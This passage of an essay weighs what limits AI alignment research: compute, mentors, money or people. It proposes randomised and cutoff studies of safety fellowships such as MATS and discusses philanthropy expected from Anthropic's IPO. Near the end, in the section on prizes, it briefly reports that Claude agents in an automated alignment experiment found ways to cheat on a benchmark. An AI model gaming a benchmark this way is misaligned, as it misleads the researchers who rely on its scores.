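where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. With *C* fixed, labour would have to rise 3.5 times to double progress. If *C* also doubled, doubling labour would be enough. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

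Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers' output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post notes that if half of the work were something other than coding, and output strictly depended on it, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work limits output less than this assumes or that much of the new code is less valuable. The second explanation has some support from a survey by METR (2026), in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

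### Compute and models that outsiders can't use

Researchers outside AI companies can do some of this work cheaply. In the August experiment, each attempt trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one chip. MATS offers technical fellows $16,000 a month for compute. One month of that funding would almost have paid for the April experiment, or it could keep one agent running day and night for the month at April's price of $22 an hour.

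Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. A donor can therefore still buy computing time for independent researchers, though the developers' share may grow a lot within a few years.

A donor can't buy access to unreleased models. In one part of the August study, a Claude model wrote training data to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This experiment required access to the early version. Chen and colleagues ran it through Anthropic's fellowship, so a company's fellowship can provide access to unreleased models as well as a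 mentor.

Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, a view that also supports its decision to build them. Researchers can begin studying many alignment questions on small models, but the failed transfer in April shows why someone eventually has to test the answers on large ones. Even well-connected outsiders depend on the companies for this. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens, but its assessors still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would help people who check the company's safety practices, but not necessarily an independent researcher with a new idea for training models.

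### Is compute or judgement the limit?

One view is that money for computing is becoming the main constraint. If an agent costs a few dollars an hour and works as well as an experienced researcher, a field can add as much labour as it can pay for, but it then needs chips to test what the agents propose. Experiments may also become more expensive. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs.

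The other view is that human judgement remains the limit. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. The August result doesn't refute this, because people chose the goal and built the benchmarks before any agent started. Wen and colleagues do question whether agents need "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, or could do as well by trying enough different ones. Trying many directions works only if there is a way to tell good results from bad ones.

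Both views are probably right about different kinds of alignment research. Where progress can be scored reliably, the experiments suggest that more compute would produce more results. Nobody has shown this for problems that lack a reliable score, such as checking whether a model more capable than its supervisors is honest.

| Observation | If compute is the limit | If human judgement is the limit |
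|---|---|---|
| A team gets twice the compute and no new staff | It produces many more results that others confirm | Unchecked results pile up |
| A team gets another senior researcher and no more compute | Experiments wait longer for chips | It produces more results that others confirm |
| Agents choose their own questions on problems without a benchmark | They do about as well as with human direction | They do much worse |
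| Companies try agents' methods on their largest models | Most work, given enough test runs | Many fail because the original test measured the wrong thing |

Comparing agents with and without human direction would be fairly cheap. Chen and colleagues made 30 runs of each kind. At $4 an hour per agent, that many runs would cost less than $60,000 even if each used five agents for 48 hours, plus the cost of chips for the experiments. If there were no benchmark, experts would have to judge the results without knowing which agents had human direction, and their time would probably be the larger expense.

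## How alignment's own records could be used for a test

Evidence from other sciences can't show which input alignment lacks now. But alignment's fellowships and funds already hold application scores, mentors' rankings and the names of people they turned away, and an economist could learn a lot from these records. The economist would first have to decide what to count as output.

### Choosing a measure

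| Measure | When a study could use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | After about a year | Quality, and work that appears as blog posts or stays inside a company |
| Citations | After several years | Good work on unpopular subjects |
| Blind expert ratings | After about six months | Value that becomes clear only later |
| Adoption by AI developers | After months or years | Theory, and work that only regulators use |
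| Staying in the field | After 18 months | Whether the person produces anything useful |

Papers are easy to count, but a lot of alignment research appears elsewhere. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong. Citations take longer to accumulate and favour crowded subjects such as interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 52% of that programme's presentations featured interpretability. A paper on interpretability has many more potential citers than an equally good one on a neglected subject.

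Adoption by a developer is the measure closest to practical use. Anthropic reports that work by its fellows became a key part of the safeguards for some of its model releases. But this measure favours researchers with contacts at a developer, and developers can adopt something harmful. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) notes that people in the field disagree seriously about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, is good or bad for safety.

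Experts can judge quality sooner, but a fellow's own mentor is a poor choice of judge. MATS asks mentors for four scores, and MATS (2026) found that a single factor explained 60–70% of the variation in them, so a mentor who likes a fellow tends to give higher scores on everything. It would be better for outside experts to score each person's best work without knowing who had won a place. People who submit nothing should get the lowest score, because leaving them out would hide the programme's effect if it helped people finish. Having three experts each spend an hour on each of 272 people would take 816 hours, nearly half a working year of the senior time that may be scarce.

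Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, recommends that the main outcome be whether an applicant is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Researchers can usually check this on public profiles without a survey.

### A few very large successes

The value of research may also come mostly from a few people. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS found it plausible that between one and five fellows were responsible for most of the programme's impact. Suppose 98% of people produce one unit of useful research each and 2% produce 100. A group of 136 would contain about three of the more productive people on average, but by chance one group could easily have one and another four, giving averages of 1.7 and 3.9 units per person. With output this uneven, a study would need about 8,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a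 20% rise in average output.

Whether people stay in the field is a much less noisy measure, because each person counts at most once. However, it counts the founder of an important organisation the same as a mediocre employee. A study could therefore use staying as its main outcome and also report how many people did work that the experts rated above a high bar set in advance.

Reviews of past grants show how hard it is to judge value afterwards. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 grants from a fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had fallen short. The other six, which had received 36% of the money, left too little information to judge, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. He at first took a lack of public results as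 a sign of failure, but some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Visible results can be ambiguous too. Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, received a $39,000 grant. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But Sempere noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead to more researchers, donors or wider social change, which is hard to measure.

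### What existing evaluations report

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, but only 72 people replied, 46% of those who had completed the first four programmes. The true share was between 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. Checking the public profiles of those who didn't reply can narrow that range.

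Even a complete count wouldn't show what MATS added, because MATS chooses people who are already able and interested. In the same survey, 30% said they would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that such people are the most likely to have entered alignment anyway. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would have done that winter if MATS hadn't existed. In reply, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Some of the rest might have entered the field later.

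MATS also asked alumni whether their publications would have happened without the program, and 78% said that they "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have. The figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" may mean very little. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main aim is to speed up careers and that not every hire needs to depend on it. That is a reasonable aim, and a study could test whether MATS achieves it by comparing how long winners and losers took to find their first job.

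"Working on AI safety" covers very different situations. MATS found that 61% of fellows were working on it full-time within five months of an extension programme in 2024, but 33% were doing independent research and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Independent researchers often need grants, so how many can stay may depend on available funding.

A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. When respondents named what had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to the field's output, but a stronger CV may only help someone get a job that another applicant would otherwise have got.

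AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor, commissioned an outside evaluation. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* followed 101 participants from three online camps. After the camp, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time. Arb then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed. It concluded that 5–10% of participants became researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000–30,000 each, with a full range of $6,000–60,000.

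Arb also surveyed participants, and four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody else among the 249 people covered changed career because of the camp, it changed the careers of 1.6% of them. None of these methods shows how many similar people began publishing without attending a camp. Two of Arb's directors are also alumni of the camp. Arb says that producing more researchers won't advance the field if money is the bottleneck, so we couldn't use even an accurate cost per new researcher to identify the constraint.

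In the discussion below the report, one of Arb's staff converted the estimate into 333 years of research per million dollars, assuming that each recruit works for ten years. After a reader objected, he discounted later years by 20% a year and counted only half the recruits, which lowered the figure to about 75 years.

Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Funders may know more than is public, since Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS. ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, responded to Thomas-Walters's post by publishing its own assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

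### How many people a simple comparison needs

Suppose 80% of fellows stay in the field and 65% of equally good people without a place do. The 65% is a guess, because nobody has published the real figure. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.65 and p₂ is 0.80. The 0.84 gives 80% power, where the earlier formula used 1.28 for 90%. The result is 7.85 × 0.3875 / 0.0225 ≈ 135.2, or 136 people per group and 272 in all. If 75% of people without a place stay, the study needs 1,091 per group.

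### Following applicants on each side of a mentor's cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes using old application scores to compare the last people admitted with those who narrowly missed. This wouldn't change how anyone is treated, and enough time has passed to see what became of earlier applicants. For MATS, the natural data to use are mentors' ranked lists. An economist would number the applicants on each list by how far they ranked from the last person to get an offer, pool the lists and look up who was working on alignment after 18 months.

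A cutoff study needs more people than a lottery because it compares the ends of two fitted lines. If scores are spread evenly, the estimate at the end of a line has four times the variance of the average of the same points. The study would therefore need about 544 people on each side of the cutoff. If an offer raised participation by 80 percentage points instead of 100, because some people declined and others got in later, the study would need 850 on each side. MATS waitlisted 63 people in summer 2026, so reaching even 544 would take nine such rounds, and several programmes would probably have to combine their records.

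MATS has another cutoff, the screening score an application needed before mentors would read it, and far more applicants were near this one. But mentors ranked almost nobody who had only just passed, so passing barely changed an applicant's chance of a place. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would therefore show little about the fellowship's effects.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives some evidence on how alike people near a mentor's cutoff are. It found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. These results cover only admitted fellows, so they probably understate what selection can detect. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives the example of Beth Barnes,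 who twice came close to being fired before she led an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center.

The main threat is that mentors' lists are short. With about 100 mentors and 189 ranked applicants, the first person on a waiting list may be clearly weaker than the last person chosen. Applicants can also appear on several lists. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* mentions people who applied to as many as 25 research groups. The study would have to count each person once and allow for their chances on every list.

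A commenter from ML4Good also objected that a cutoff study never compares the strongest participants with anyone similar. He expected the best three in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another commenter, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. Neither has data on this. A cutoff study could help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

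As in a cutoff study of grants, if applicants who narrowly missed selection quickly filled vacant posts, that would suggest a shortage of people. If only those without another income fell behind, the constraint would more likely be money. If those with another income fell behind too, it would probably be supervision. Comparing these two groups would require an even larger sample, because each estimate would use only part of it.

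### A lottery for the last places

No alignment programme appears to have published a lottery of this kind, though a commenter on Thomas-Walters's post suggested that MATS randomise one round. A milder version would randomise only a minority of places. Mentors would mark the applicants they were willing to supervise and choose their favourites, and a draw among the other marked applicants would fill the remaining places.

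In a round like summer 2026, MATS could allocate the last 40 places by lottery among the 40 people who would have received them and the 63 on the waiting list. The main outcome would again be whether people were working on alignment after 18 months, with blind ratings as a second measure. MATS now runs three rounds a year, so a year of lotteries would produce 120 winners and 189 losers. That would give about 85% power to detect a rise from 65% to 80% in the share working on alignment.

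This draw would show whether a fellowship helps, but a fellowship combines a stipend with a mentor. To separate their effects, the draw could assign each person only a stipend, only a mentor, both, or neither. The table gives invented percentages of people still in the field under each hypothesis.

| Offer | If money is scarce | If mentors are scarce | If people are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 78% |
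| Stipend only | 72% | 53% | 79% |
| Mentor only | 54% | 72% | 80% |
| Both | 76% | 76% | 81% |

A study of 272 people would be enough to measure both the average effect of a stipend and the average effect of a mentor, if each were about 15 percentage points. Detecting a 15-point difference between a stipend's effect on people with a mentor and its effect on people without one would again take four times as many, or about 1,088. The difference could be much larger if researchers need both inputs in fixed proportions. If 50% stayed in each of the first three groups and 80% in the last, it would be 30 points, and about 320 people would be enough.

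Extra mentors may not be hard to find. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS expected to accept 80 fellows, while 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows. Some of those mentors fell below MATS's standard, so the experiment would measure the effect of the additional mentors a funder could get, who may be worse than the current ones. The main threat to the experiment is that people given only a stipend or only a mentor may find the other themselves. If those with only a stipend found mentors, the groups would be more alike and the effect of mentoring would look smaller than it is.

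### Giving mentors an extra place at random

In winter 2023–24, MATS didn't have enough money to admit everyone its mentors wanted, so its executives decided how many fellows each mentor got by estimating what one more would add. For example, an eighth fellow for an experienced mentor might be worth less than a first fellow for a new one. In the report that describes this, MATS also calls mentor time the limiting constraint, so it named both money and mentors as constraints in the same year.

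MATS could learn more by offering a random half of its roughly 100 mentors one extra funded place each. Their responses would be informative before anyone published a paper. If a mentor turned the place down for lack of time, that would be evidence that mentors are scarce. If a mentor wanted another fellow but found no one good enough, that would point to a shortage of people. If mentors filled their places and their groups produced more, a lack of money had been limiting them.

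The comparison should cover the whole group's output, including the mentor's own research. Rocket and colleagues report that 95% of mentors expected an additional fellow to slow their own projects. The study should also compare only the fellows whom mentors had chosen before the draw, to see whether crowding harmed them. Including the extra fellow could lower the average even if crowding did no harm, because that fellow comes from further down the list and may be weaker.

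The main weakness is the small number of mentors. With 50 mentors in each half, the study would have 80% power only for differences in group output of at least 0.56 standard deviations. Three rounds would lower that threshold to 0.32, but the improvement would be smaller if many of the same mentors returned.

A program could instead vary hours of supervision at random. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS fellow reported gaining ten productive hours from the help of the program's research managers, and the median mentor reported gaining four. These figures are participants' own guesses, which MATS could test by randomly giving some groups more research management than others.

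### From three estimates to output per dollar

To find the binding constraint, a funder has to measure the effects of money, mentors and people on the same scale. None of the three designs changes the number of applicants, so the estimate for people would need another source. For example, programmes could advertise at a random half of a list of universities and count how many more people entered the field from those universities than from the other half. The figures below are invented, with error ranges like those of trials with a few hundred participants.

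| What the money buys | Cost per person | Extra people in the field per 100 (95% interval) | Extra people per $1 million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stipend for someone with a mentor | $40,000 | 12 (1 to 23) | 3.0 (0.3 to 5.8) |
| A mentor for someone with a stipend | $15,000 | 15 (4 to 26) | 10.0 (2.7 to 17.3) |
| One more qualified applicant | $10,000 | 4 (−3 to 11) | 4.0 (−3.0 to 11.0) |

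Spending on mentors looks best, but the intervals overlap. Its estimated advantage over stipends is seven people per million dollars, with an interval from −0.8 to 14.8. If the estimates are independent and the funder had no earlier opinion, there is about a 96% chance that mentors are a better buy than stipends and an 88% chance that they are a better buy than recruitment. These probabilities are high enough to act on, even though neither difference is statistically significant.

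The ranges leave out uncertainty about costs. The $15,000 figure is based on a mentor spending 22 hours on each fellow, with each hour valued at about $680. If an hour of the mentor's research were worth more than about $2,300, stipends would be a better use of money. The last column counts people, not their output, so a funder would have to adjust it if blind ratings showed that one route produced better researchers.

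### When one person's place affects another's

All these designs compare people who may compete with each other. Suppose 272 applicants enter a draw and employers have alignment jobs for 197 of them, regardless of who wins. If the 136 winners are better at interviews, they might take 109 of the jobs and leave 88 for the losers. The study would show a large effect, with 80% of winners and 65% of losers staying, even though the field had gained no researchers.

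Employers can help detect this. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time they hire, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. If a third of the posts would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, mentoring would add about seven extra people per million dollars instead of ten.

Applicants who lose the draw can also join other programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists the Anthropic, OpenAI and Astra fellowships at the same career stage as MATS. Clay, who compiled the data on more than 600 alumni, found that over 10% of fellows went on to a second fellowship. If 30% of losers found an equally good programme, 69.5% of losers would stay instead of 65%, and the trial would need 265 people per group instead of 136. Programmes could avoid much of this by holding a joint draw and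 sharing their records, though they couldn't fairly forbid losers from applying elsewhere.

### Consent and delay

People who applied for a fellowship gave their scores and histories for the application, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters says programmes would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment of their legitimate interest in using the data, and should remove names before the analysis. If only successful people agree, the results will be misleading. Asking every future applicant for consent before deciding on their application would avoid this. Publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan before the analysis would make it harder for a programme to release only the results it liked.

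Results about individuals need careful handling even when the information is public. Sempere kept most of his grant-by-grant judgements private, partly because a mistaken review could do a grantee disproportionate harm. A lottery also needs applicants' informed agreement. Some commenters thought it would be unfair to turn away the best applicant by chance, which is a good reason to limit the draw to the last places, where mentors are least sure of their ranking.

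Kidd doubts that randomising a round would be worth it. He argues that every cohort matters if very capable AI is only a few years away, that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. A draw among people whom mentors have already accepted meets the objection about mentors' choice. The programme would also lose little output. If mentors' own choices for the last 40 places would have produced 5% more than the people drawn, the loss would equal the work of two fellows out of 126, or about 1.6% of the programme's output.

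The delay is a more serious problem. A three-round lottery that began in early 2027 would not produce its full 18-month results until 2029, by which time AI agents may do much of the work that juniors do now. Analysing old application records could give a first answer within months, and measuring how mentors respond to extra places would take only one selection round. A lottery could start at the same time, with expert ratings available after six months.

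## How the answer should change what donors fund

Donors will have to choose before most of these studies have results, and they may soon have far more money to give. The next dollar should go wherever it adds most to research output. Because the return on any use falls as more money goes into it, a donor giving $50,000 can put it all into the best use, while one giving $500 million will usually have to spread it across several, so that the last dollar in each adds about the same.

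A donor also has to allow for what other funders will do. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for a programme anyway, a $1 million gift to that programme saves Coefficient Giving $1 million. The gift's effect then depends on how Coefficient Giving spends the savings. If its staff have no time to investigate more grants, the gift may achieve nothing for a year.

### What to buy

If money is scarce, donors should make more and larger grants. Multi-year grants would also spare researchers the cuts that US laboratories made when their NIH renewals came late. A new donor can save time by starting with proposals that another funder has already reviewed. UK AISI, for example, could say which of the 41 unfunded proposals on its shortlist it would have supported with a larger budget.

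If mentors are scarce, a donor can pay to hire research managers, recruit new senior researchers, or free existing ones from other duties. Suppose replacing a professor's teaching for a year costs $60,000 and frees 400 hours, at $150 an hour. A research manager who costs $150,000 and saves mentors eight hours on each of 90 fellows frees 720 hours, at $208 an hour. Teaching relief is cheaper if the professor spends all the freed time on supervision, but if half goes to their own research, an hour of supervision costs $300. A donor should therefore agree with the professor on a number of fellows before paying. Senior recruits can add more hours than either, provided they come from outside alignment, since hiring from another alignment organisation moves the shortage there.

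If people are scarce, larger grants would partly go to higher pay, so the money should go to recruitment and career changes. Suppose 100 engineers each get $60,000 to retrain for six months, and 40 of them stay in alignment, compared with 15 who would have moved without the grant. Each extra researcher costs $240,000. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek suggests that fellowships could more cheaply share a database of strong applicants they had to reject, and let those applicants skip the first round elsewhere. She also found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although employers want those skills.

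### How much money is coming?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that commitment at $112 billion at the same share price. The company also plans a public benefit fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

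Employees are another source of funding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of them take part in a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they donate. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add $53 billion.

Much of this may arrive late or not at all. Anthropic's stock market filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. The pledges' value also depends on the share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that they were worth $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Canelakes reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, and at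 $87.64 on November 23. That drop reduced the value of the founders' pledges from about $131 billion to $118 billion.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. Even then, donors can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the money on. US private foundations, by contrast, have to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year (Fortune, August 2026).

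Nobody knows how much of the giving from AI fortunes will go to alignment. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company, and it gives helping workers harmed by AI as an example of what the fund might do. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). One of the foundation's largest pledges concerns job losses, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026). The Center for Global Development, a research institute, thinks AI fortunes could produce $50–100 billion of giving a year, and its *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) argues for causes such as malaria nets.

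Suppose the founders pay out $112 billion evenly over 20 years, or $5.6 billion a year. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $280 million a year, equal to about a quarter of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to grant for AI in 2026. If 30% did, the extra $1.7 billion a year would exceed that whole amount.

### Too few people to give it away

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at a few dozen and draws on Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, and that they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals fail or wait too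 long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend for the same reason. Most of these warnings come from funders who are hiring, or from organisations they support, such as 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Better evidence comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which tripled its staff in about a year and whose grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. Its staff thought the later grants achieved about as much per dollar as the earlier ones. If good proposals had been running out, the extra $100 million should have gone to weaker ones. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of them were too recent to have produced much.

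One critic doubted that grantmakers are in short supply. If 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 make grants, each grantmaker is responsible for only 28 people, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grant. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the better comparison is with everyone who could be working in the field if somebody funded them. The critic wasn't persuaded, and said that a field with plenty of money and few projects might need its grantmakers to start some themselves. This is a fair objection, because another grantmaker helps when good proposals are waiting for review, but a founder may be more useful when nobody has proposed anything good.

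### Four ways to move more money

| Method | What it asks of a funder's staff | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Hire and train grantmakers | A lot of time for each recruit at first | New organisations that need a founder |
| Give budgets to regrantors | Choosing and checking the regrantors | Small grants to people they know |
| Draw lots among fundable proposals | A quick screen | Many similar proposals |
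| Offer prizes | Writing rules and judging results | Problems with a reliable test |

Hiring grantmakers is slow. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the manager at Coefficient Giving says the organisation often hires fewer people than planned and had to extend a deadline because too few people applied. Hazell thought people with about six years' experience were scarce. The manager disagreed, because several of the team's generalists had come almost straight from university, but added that the organisation can take only so many juniors before it needs more managers. Grantmaking therefore has its own shortage of mentors. It is also hard to learn from outside, since funders keep most of their reasoning in private documents. Fellowships inside a funder, which Coefficient Giving already offers, are a sensible way to learn it.

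A regrantor is someone outside a funder's permanent staff who receives a budget to give away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar by hiring people for a month or two to investigate organisations and allocate millions of dollars. This brings in experienced people who would give ten hours a week but don't want a full-time job, and who may know researchers that a large funder has missed. The manager at Coefficient Giving replied that such grants mostly respond to applications, while finding a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it takes much longer. Sometimes Coefficient Giving also knows something unfavourable about a grantee that a temporary grantmaker doesn't. One reader suggested that it tell the other fund. Regrantors may also favour their friends, so a funder should at least make them declare personal ties.

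Lotteries save time when reviewers can't tell fundable proposals apart, but they don't attract better ones. For existing grantees, a funder that is short of staff can do something even simpler and renew their grants at the current level until someone has time for a proper review.

A prize lets a funder pay for results without guessing who will achieve them. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million in 1996 for a private crewed spacecraft that could fly twice within two weeks. By the time a team won in 2004, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million. Nobody won the main Google Lunar XPRIZE before it expired, so the entrants bore most of the cost. Because entrants pay their own costs first, prizes suit companies and well-funded laboratories better than an independent researcher without savings.

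A $10 million prize for alignment research would give people a strong reason to look for ways to cheat on its benchmark. Claude agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment found ways to cheat on one without any money at stake. A funder could keep the final test secret and pay experts to examine the winning methods, but this takes up senior researchers' time, so prizes are a poor remedy if mentors are the constraint.

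### Giving now or after the windfall

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in December 2025 that donors should give before Anthropic's employees do. He imagined a charity that will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, and a donor deciding when to give it $200,000. The table shows the value of each choice, assuming that every doubling of a year's budget is worth the same amount, counted as 1.

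| What the donor does | Others give $10 million next year | Others give only $1 million next year |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everything this year | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gives half each year | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Gives everything next year | 0.03 | 0.26 |

If the windfall comes, giving now is worth about nine times as much as waiting, and the donor's investments would have to grow tenfold in a year to make waiting worthwhile. If it doesn't come, giving now is still almost as good as splitting the gift. Doubts about Anthropic's pledges therefore barely weaken Kaufman's argument for giving now, which still applies because most employees' shares remain locked.

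A commenter raised the stronger objection that large funders could foresee the windfall and should already have moved money from later years to earlier ones, until a dollar did equal good in each. But Coefficient Giving says it lacks the staff to spend faster, so some difference probably remains. The staff shortage also limits what small donors can do, because their money helps most at organisations that can use it without waiting for a large funder.

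Some people left their jobs to start organisations because they expected FTX money, and when FTX collapsed they had to compete for much less. A donor who gives early should therefore avoid commitments that only a windfall could sustain. Training research managers and grantmakers is a better choice, because they would be useful on today's budgets and ready if budgets grew.

### Research or advocacy

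*Stop donating to AI safety research* describes the field as "flush with money, yet starving for advocacy". In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave MATS nearly $40 million, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government that year, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. The post argues that companies will ignore costly safety techniques unless the law requires them, so lobbying decides whether research gets used. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) also treats policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research.

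American donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to organisations that may lobby freely. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity at a personal cost of $658,750 after federal tax. For the same cost, the donor could give only $658,750 to a lobbying organisation, so lobbying has to achieve 1.52 times as much per dollar to be the better use of the money.

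Readers corrected parts of the case. The post had found only three policy grants among Coefficient Giving's 158 AI grants in 2025, but one reader named five more, each above $1 million. Another said that campaigning charities are also short of money, whatever their tax status. Advocacy has also grown since the post. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, though some advocates would hesitate to rely on an AI company's money.

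A large research budget doesn't show that the next research dollar would be wasted. That dollar would be wasted if mentors were the constraint and the grant paid only for juniors. Advocacy would then be a better use of the money, even though it was no more effective than before. If money were the constraint, research could still have a high return despite its $40 million grants. The choice between research and advocacy therefore depends partly on what constrains research, which is still unknown, and partly on how much a law is worth compared with a research result, which no measure of research output can settle.

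There is a little evidence about what advocacy itself lacks. A commenter with five or six years of lobbying experience had looked for up to a year and found only one or two suitable openings in Britain, as we would expect if advocacy groups were short of money. But ControlAI, one of the groups the post recommends, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so it can't badly need small donations.

### Does money from AI company staff bias what gets funded?

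Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects Anthropic employees' money to favour alignment research, model evaluations and pragmatic governance work, with little going to groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that critics of AI companies' giving see it as an attempt to win public goodwill.

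Donors can bias a field without meaning to. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has noted that many of the company's employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that review it. A reviewer who hopes for such gifts has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic even if nobody asks for leniency. METR accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.

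Leif Wenar, a philosopher and sharp critic of effective altruism, would be very enthusiastic about employees using their money to improve an industry they know well. Their expertise could also ease the shortage of grantmakers. The risk of relying on their money probably matters less for alignment research than for auditing, because other researchers can test whether a training method works, while outsiders can't easily repeat an audit that needed access to secret models. But if most donors shared one employer's view of the problem, they could still fund a narrower range of research questions.

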